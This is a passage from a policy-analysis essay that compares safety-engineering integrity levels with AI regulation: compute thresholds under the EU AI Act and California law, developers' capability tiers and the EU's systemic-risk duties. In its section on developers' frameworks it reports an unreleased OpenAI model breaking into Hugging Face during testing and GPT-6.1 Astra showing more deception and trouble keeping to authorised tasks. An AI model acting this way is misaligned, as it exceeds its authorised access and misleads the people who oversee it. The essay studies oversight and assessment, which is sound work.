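Defenders of the standards cite aviation's safety record. By the mid-2010s more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and no loss of an aircraft in passenger service had been attributed to software failure. Graydon and Holloway agree that the record is excellent but doubt that it proves the standard works. Careful companies might build safe software under any standard, and several workshop participants thought the best teams would do so without one. The record is also weak evidence about individual levels, because an aircraft carries software of several levels along with backup systems and pilots.

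DO-178C also deals mainly with whether software meets its requirements, and the requirements may be wrong. In the two 737 MAX crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading, as its designers had intended it to do if the reading was accurate. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that mistakes in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in code.

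A better argument for levels is that checking takes so much work that developers need some way to choose what to check first. German estimated that about 10% of a military aircraft's software, or 500,000 lines, was safety-critical. The most rigorous technique in the article, a mathematical proof that code matches its specification, covered about five lines per person per day. At that rate, proving the safety-critical part would take roughly 450 person-years, and proving all the software would take about 4,500.

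This argument doesn't require anyone to know the failure rate, but it depends on the extra work finding important flaws. German's experience suggests that cost is a poor guide to whether it does. Independent reviewers reading through the code found about 60% of all the flaws discovered, while analysing what each path through a program computes cost the most for the share it found. Customers can also undermine the rationing. Nordland (2012), in *A Devil's Advocate on SIL 4*, observes that many demand SIL 4, the top level, by default, often without justification, although nobody can prove that a system has achieved it.

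Levels also give customers, suppliers and regulators a common vocabulary. Redmill, despite the criticism, considers "SIL 2" a convenient shorthand for a failure rate and the work that goes with it. It is useful only if people agree on what it means. Redmill had heard an engineer say of IEC 61508 that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", but the standard has no such rule. A British defence standard did allow developers to combine lower-level components into a higher-level function, under strict conditions. More than a decade later, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what a developer could claim after following the practices for a given SIL.

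An integrity level can still be useful to a regulator when its meaning is disputed. Graydon and Holloway note that certifiers can withhold approval until a developer adopts a safer design or better tools. This power can improve safety even if the written requirements are imperfect, provided the certifiers can recognise a dangerous system.

The evidence supports using integrity levels to decide where to concentrate checks, but it doesn't support treating a level as an achieved failure rate or show how much safety each higher level adds. Littlewood and Strigini regard the failure to document years of results from these methods as an important missed opportunity. Regulators who adopt such levels for AI could avoid the same failure by recording, from the first assessments, which flaws each depth of assessment finds and which are discovered only later.

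## Training compute as the rule that assigns a tier

Engineers set a software integrity level by asking what would happen if the software failed, whereas the main AI laws start from how much computation was used to train a model. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains, the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, and it places extra duties on their providers. According to the National Law Review, California's frontier AI law sets a threshold ten times higher, covering any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

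### Estimating training compute

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, the developer's computers perform about two operations per parameter (another name for a weight) to make a prediction. They perform about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

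Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. With this much text, a model crosses the EU's threshold at about 111 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion.

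An auditor can check the declared figure against the hardware. Suppose the developer of the larger model used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed. Together they would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish training in about 104 days. If invoices showed that the same chips trained the model for a year, the declared figure would look far too low.

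Model design and numerical precision can both change the result. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parameters are active for each token, and the formula counts only those. A 400-billion-parameter model that uses 40 billion at a time needs a tenth of the compute it would need if it used them all, and falls below both thresholds. Chips can also perform more operations in the same time by using lower-precision numbers, but a simple count of operations does not adjust for precision.

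### A proxy that developers know in advance

Training compute is loosely connected to harm, because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can usually do more damage. But a developer can waste a huge training run on poor data, and an excellent translation model may be of little use to somebody planning an attack. Compute measures neither the consequence of a failure nor its likelihood.

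A single compute threshold also creates only two categories, much like the first edition of IEEE 1012. Legislators could add thresholds to create more tiers, but a tenfold increase in compute doesn't correspond to any particular increase in the severity of harm.

The advantage of assigning tiers by training compute is that developers know the figure early. They have to reserve chips before training starts, so they can work out whether a model will cross the threshold while there is still time to arrange an assessment.

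Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. They therefore considered it the best available first filter, but they didn't think it should determine a model's safeguards by itself. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, such as evaluations, and the results would inform the choice of safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise treats compute as an initial filter and uses capability and risk thresholds for other purposes.

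Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against compute thresholds the same year. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, she questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete.

When training compute is used as a first filter for external assessment, Hooker's warning about obsolescence is a more serious objection than compute being a poor proxy for risk. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold pays for an unnecessary evaluation, but nobody has to evaluate a dangerous model that falls below it. Level E in aviation has the same weakness.

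Legislators have kept using compute anyway. California adopted its compute threshold in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25, was circulating in Congress in October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

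### How efficiency gains erode a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast this happens. It first places 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The method treats each score as depending on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models' scores link the benchmarks.

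They then assumed that a model's capability *C* rises with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the capability gained from extra compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the training methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because the models in each family share the same data and algorithms. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

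At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today needs about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The last figure is below both thresholds. The individual LLaMA families give quite different rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (LLaMA 2) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
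| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20-fold (LLaMA 3.1) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, and their full range runs from 1-fold (no erosion) to 50-fold. The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, the gains would shrink as the required compute fell, and the figures for the second year are probably too low.

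Better methods also make models more capable at the same level of training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate this gain at around 0.3 units a year on their scale, roughly half the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If legislators leave a compute threshold unchanged, the models just below it become more capable every year.

### Frontier models below California's line

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided evidence that this has already happened. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, a colleague clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, a later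 stage of training that rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks.

California's threshold therefore misses some frontier models. Anthropic may well be covered anyway, since a single larger model brings a developer under the law. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considered the statement consistent with higher compute totals for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. But a competitor that trained only models like the smaller Claude models could match some frontier models without becoming a "frontier developer" under the law.

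The disclosure also weakens the argument that outsiders can verify compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Nesov, for example, had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, and then had to work out how it could have taken only a quarter of that. An auditor with access to invoices and training records could estimate compute much more accurately, but the threshold is supposed to identify which developers need an auditor.

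Counting the models that exceed each compute threshold is also hard. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so a count has to rely on outside estimates, and an error of a factor of three or four can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

How much compute frontier models use also affects the argument about where to draw the line. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that such a line would burden smaller developers with costs that richer rivals could absorb more easily. Kaplan's statement suggests that the gap is less than tenfold for many leading models. The objection about cost still has some force, but it depends on what assessment is required above the line. A short capability test for every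 model above 10^25 would cost a small developer far less than a full audit.

Building a leading model may still be expensive despite the disclosure. backslashN feared that the disclosure undermined international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26.

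### Capability gained after the first stage of training

Even an exact figure for training compute leaves out inference compute, the computing power a model uses to produce its answers. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models generate intermediate steps before a final answer has greatly improved their performance, especially on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

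Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 100-billion-parameter model would need 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^17 to reason through a million. The longer attempt doesn't count toward the threshold, and it takes only about one 45-millionth of the computing power used in training. A user with a large budget may therefore get results that the developer never saw in testing, while the model's tier stays the same.

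Reinforcement learning counts as training, but a small amount of it can have a large effect. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* describes three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, with nearly identical pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. On Anthropic's internal capability index, the three models scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test conditions varied, so small differences may mean little, but o3's 12-point lead is hard to explain by pretraining.

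Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

### Moving the line

Legislators could keep using a compute threshold and change the number. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature. If the sixfold estimate is right, a year's delay in acting on a recommendation would leave the threshold six times too high for the capability it was meant to cover.

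The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria for the review, which show why compute is hard to replace. They include whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two and less well on the third, at least when outsiders lack access to the developer's records.

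The department also has to decide whether the compute threshold should track a fixed level of capability or the frontier. To track a fixed level of capability, the threshold would have to fall about sixfold a year, and it would soon cover many small developers. A threshold that tracks the frontier might have to rise as the leading companies train larger models, and older models would then drop out of the category while remaining as capable as before. The statute suggests tracking the frontier, since the review is meant to keep the definition applied to frontier models.

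Software integrity levels depend on the harm a failure could cause. A new safeguard could justify moving a reactor's shutdown software to a lower level, but the construction of a more dangerous reactor elsewhere would not. By the same reasoning, a regulator could release an older AI model from scrutiny if defences against its misuse had improved, but would need evidence that they had.

### Measuring the result of training

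A capability index avoids the erosion problem because it measures the finished model. The index that Ho and colleagues built predicts other results fairly well. It explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of the longest tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a task takes a human.

But an index score is available only after training, when a developer may already be using the model internally. A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model could have a modest score and still be unusually helpful to somebody making a biological weapon. The score also depends on the choice of tests, since splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight.

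Pretraining loss is available earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki wanted to slow development down, but a regulator could also use pretraining loss to assign a tier.

Pretraining loss would be a weak rule by itself. Companies measure loss on different data, so their figures are hard to compare, and developers could manipulate them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably have a higher loss on ordinary text than its capabilities would suggest. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan also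 worries that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

Anthropic's alternative combines tests of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and AI's role in developing new systems. Independent evaluators with access to the company's internal processes would take part. This is much closer to what an assessor needs to know than a count of operations, but a company can't calculate it before training and a regulator can't check it easily.

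### Assigning the tier to the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that regulation should target companies instead of individual models, for instance based on how much a company spends on AI research and development. A company knows its budget in advance, and auditors are used to checking accounts. Spending also covers experiments, reinforcement learning and internal use of AI, so more efficient training would not by itself move a large company out of the tier.

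California's law already bases some obligations on the company itself. Its most demanding obligations apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. This spares small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a well-funded laboratory could train a leading model before it had anything to sell.

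A company tier suits the parts of an assessment that concern the whole organisation, such as its security, its safety culture and the pressure on its staff. It is less useful for deciding how thoroughly to test each model. A large developer may release both a small model for summarising emails and one that can find serious flaws in software, and both would get the same tier. Under IEEE 1012, the checkers assign an integrity level to each piece of software rather than to its manufacturer, so the software in a company's car radios and brakes can have different levels.

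## Capability tiers in developers' safety frameworks

The leading AI developers already sort their models by capability. Each publishes a safety framework that names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and describes how the company will respond when a model reaches it. These thresholds resemble software integrity levels more than counts of training operations do, because they at least start from a possible harm.

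### Anthropic's four thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. One concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

| Threshold | What puts a system over it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | Filters that block dangerous answers, access controls, rewards for finding ways around the filters, and security controls |
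| New chemical and biological weapons | It can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | At least the same protections, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough that sabotage is plausible | Regular public reports on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk |
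| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has doubled the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and outside review of risk reports |

The misalignment threshold most resembles an integrity level because it depends on what the system is used for. A model that answers customers' questions might fall below it, but the same model could cross it if Anthropic used it to help train its successor. The two weapons thresholds depend instead on what the model can help a user do.

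Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the most precise test, which requires the effective scale of training to grow at double the pace. If a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods in a year, the effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, it grows 81-fold, as much as it normally would in two years. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

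Even this test has been open to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and that METR calculated from the unredacted report that it was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

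On November 10, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind the declaration for readers to check them.

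Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment and how to respond. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

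The same two people propose changes to the thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised the automated research threshold in April and July 2026, and the one for new weapons in May. Under the July wording, the company would not count the research threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic says it made this change because the threshold should capture the start of rapid self-improvement. That is a reasonable aim, and Anthropic published the change. But a regulator who had tied an audit to this threshold would have had no say when it changed twice in four months.

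Earlier versions also bound Anthropic more tightly. The original policy matched each capability level with a set of required protections, called an AI Safety Level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

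### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one with Critical capability could open a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

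In cybersecurity, for instance, a model reaches High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to require. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

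In the 2025 text, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, but it promised to halt development of any such model until it had. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI tightened its security and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI therefore worked out much of what its top tier required only once a model seemed to have reached it.

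A company can misjudge a model's tier. The same summer, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now requires monitoring of every token during reinforcement learning for any model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model, which takes about 20% more compute. This requirement still depends on a correct estimate of the model's capability.

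OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the whole framework. It is also somewhat unclear who will apply it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI disputed.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its tiers Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets levels for misuse in areas such as weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, as well as for AI research and misalignment. The company also sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before the level itself, which leaves time to prepare. When a model reaches a misuse level, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before general release, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe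 enough for a particular use.

xAI took a different approach in its August 2025 framework, which used scores on public benchmarks. To be acceptable for release, a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

Anyone with access to the model can repeat a test like MASK, whereas an outsider would struggle to check whether a model could replace a rare weapons specialist. But a cutoff at lying 50% of the time seems arbitrary, and a developer can train a model to do well on a public test without making it more honest elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the danger they care about and rely on judgment to measure it. xAI specified a measurement, but how it relates to the danger is unclear.

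### What reaching a tier sets in motion

A tier could trigger safeguards, further internal evaluation or external review. Nearly all the detail in these frameworks concerns safeguards, such as filters and protection for the model's weights.

A company needs test results to assign a model to a tier, so most internal evaluation has to come first. Developers therefore schedule it by time, scale or release. In 2024, Anthropic required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements following the main training run. The earlier limit was three months, which Anthropic found pushed teams to test often rather than well. Its current policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, with separate analyses of significantly more capable models in between. OpenAI measures the tracked capabilities for each deployment its framework covers.

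Anthropic's policy contains the clearest link between a tier and external review. The company must obtain at least one outside review of a risk report if two conditions hold:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated research threshold.
- The public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

The reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The policy also lists what the reviewer must cover:

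- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
- where the reviewer disagrees with its main claims
- how Anthropic could reduce the risks further
- whether the redactions were justified, and whether they affect any disagreement

This goes further than promising a review, because it specifies the questions, the main document and a rough deadline. It doesn't require the reviewer to test the model, interview staff or examine the data behind the report, although Anthropic expects to spend some time answering questions. In IEEE 1012 terms, the work is closer to the lower levels, where checkers review the developer's tests, than to level 3, where they must design their own. METR's autumn review went well beyond this minimum because Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data.

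The trigger for outside review is also narrow. A model that crossed only the weapons thresholds would not require a review, however dangerous it was, unless the trust asked for one. A model that crossed the research threshold would not require one either if Anthropic published its report nearly in full. It is also unclear whether the November declaration obliges Anthropic to have its next report reviewed, because the review clause applies to a model that crosses the threshold, while Anthropic based the declaration on future models and the company's overall pace.

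Anthropic also commits to a third-party check, roughly once a year, on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The commitment applies whatever tier its models are in, and the reviewer does not judge whether the results were safe.

OpenAI leaves more to its own discretion. Under its 2025 framework, it will have third parties evaluate capabilities or stress-test safeguards if it decides that a deployment warrants this and suitable testers are available. For Astra, it promised testing by government agencies and selected safety organisations but did not specify what they would do or how long they would have. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk that the company has not dealt with, the company aims to inform governments, which is useful but is not an assessment.

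OpenAI has since begun a pilot in which four outside organisations examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover scope, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. A tier would have to specify these terms to determine the depth of an assessment, but for now the company negotiates them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

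### The comparison with safety integrity levels

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, suggest in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI Safety Levels and Critical Capability Levels are a potential counterpart to the safety integrity levels (SILs) used in safety engineering. They discuss the idea only briefly, in a paper mainly about safety cases. The one major difference they identify is that industry standards usually back SILs, whereas AI developers set their own levels under voluntary commitments. They recommend developing equivalent standards for particular AI hazards, while acknowledging engineers' long-standing reservations about SILs.

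Capability tiers most resemble software integrity levels where the severity of the potential harm determines how much a company must do. OpenAI requires more for a model that could create a new way to cause mass death than for one that makes an existing way easier. Anthropic recommends stronger security for models that could help design new weapons than for models that could help with known weapons.

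The comparison between capability tiers and SILs works less well for how the levels are derived. An engineer choosing a SIL for a boiler's fuel cut-off starts with how often an explosion would be tolerable and calculates how reliable the cut-off must be. Anthropic and OpenAI start with a capability and judge whether the safeguards are good enough, without giving a tolerable probability of catastrophe from which to derive the necessary protection.

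Without a common standard, the same capability gain can cross one developer's threshold but not another's. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace. If AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies, Anthropic could be over its threshold while OpenAI remained below its fivefold criterion. OpenAI also has a cybersecurity threshold, but Anthropic's table has none, so no Anthropic tier corresponds directly to Astra's designation. The EU's Code of Practice sets some shared criteria for frameworks, but companies still set their own thresholds.

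Developers also assign and revise the tiers themselves. Under IEEE 1012, the checkers must verify the level that the developer has assigned. Anthropic's required review comes closest to this, because the reviewer can publicly dispute the company's main claims, but it happens only after Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model fell below the threshold, that decision would not trigger the review that might correct it. IEEE 1012 avoids this problem by requiring the criticality analysis at every level.

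Integrity levels and developers' tiers also differ in a way that Feakins and colleagues do not discuss. An integrity level mainly determines what people must check, while a developer's tier mainly determines which protections the company must have.

The parallel has also weakened at Anthropic, which now uses AI Safety Levels only to describe its present protections. For future capabilities, the company found fixed lists of controls too rigid and prefers to state what a developer must be able to argue. This suits a field in which the best methods change every few months, but it makes the assessor's job harder because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough, and neither can settle the matter by pointing to a missing task.

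### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured how much such policies commit companies to do. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements, so readers can challenge individual judgments.

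Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
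| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the largest gap between the median and the best existing practice, which suggests that companies could improve it without waiting for scientific advances. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Best existing practice is weakest in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

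The scores reflect what companies wrote down, so a firm with careful habits and a vague policy would score badly. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgment. The benchmark came from earlier work by some of the same researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI. The results predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework.

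Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such language makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. An external auditor can check whether a company ran a test it promised to run, but has little to verify if the company promised only to consider running it.

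### A model can fail at any tier

On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

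OpenAI had been preparing to release a Critical model with stronger safeguards, so even its highest capability tier did not rule out release. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved, and a less capable model could fail for the same reason, though it would probably do less damage.

Developers' capability tiers mostly measure how much harm a model could do. Alignment tests help show how likely it is to do harm that nobody asked for. IEEE's alternative matrix combines consequence and likelihood. An assessor who relied on developers' tiers alone could spend months on a capable model that behaves well and overlook a weaker one that deceives its users.

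A better arrangement would require some alignment testing at every tier, with the capability tier determining how thorough it is. It would also have to start before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places alignment tests at the point when the company begins using a model internally. Even that may be too late for some models, since the model that broke into Hugging Face was still being tested at the time.

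## The EU's systemic-risk designation and the assessment it requires

Developers write their own capability tiers, but EU law determines whether a model belongs to the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The category brings legal duties for the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The law does not grade models within the category, and any such grading comes from a voluntary code of practice.

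### How a model enters the category

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The EU therefore treats training compute as evidence of capability, whereas California makes it part of the definition of the models its law covers. A provider must still notify the Commission if its model used less compute but matches the most advanced models. This partly addresses Hooker's warning that compute thresholds can become obsolete, but only if someone tests the models below the threshold.

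The EU also counts operations used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, such as text that another model writes for use in training, according to *Recital 111* in the Act's explanatory preamble. The 100-billion-parameter model, at 9 × 10^24 operations, falls just below the 10^25 threshold. Suppose another model of the same size wrote 10 trillion of the first model's 15 trillion training tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, generating that text adds 2 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

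Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, under the Act, providers are expected to know whether a model will meet the condition before they finish it, because they have to allocate computing power in advance.

With the notification, the provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. A provider that notifies early may have to make this argument before it has finished training the model.

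The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria for it to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
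- results from benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The last two come closest to measuring how much depends on the software, as an integrity level does. But they count users without measuring what those users would lose. A model that 10,000 firms use to draft emails would meet the presumption of high reach, while one that helps run three chemical plants would not.

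A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. Article 52 doesn't give this option to a provider whose model was classified as systemic-risk through the compute presumption. Under IEEE 1012, by contrast, any element's integrity level can be lowered.

### The same four duties for every model

Once a model is in the category, its provider has four extra duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

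- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

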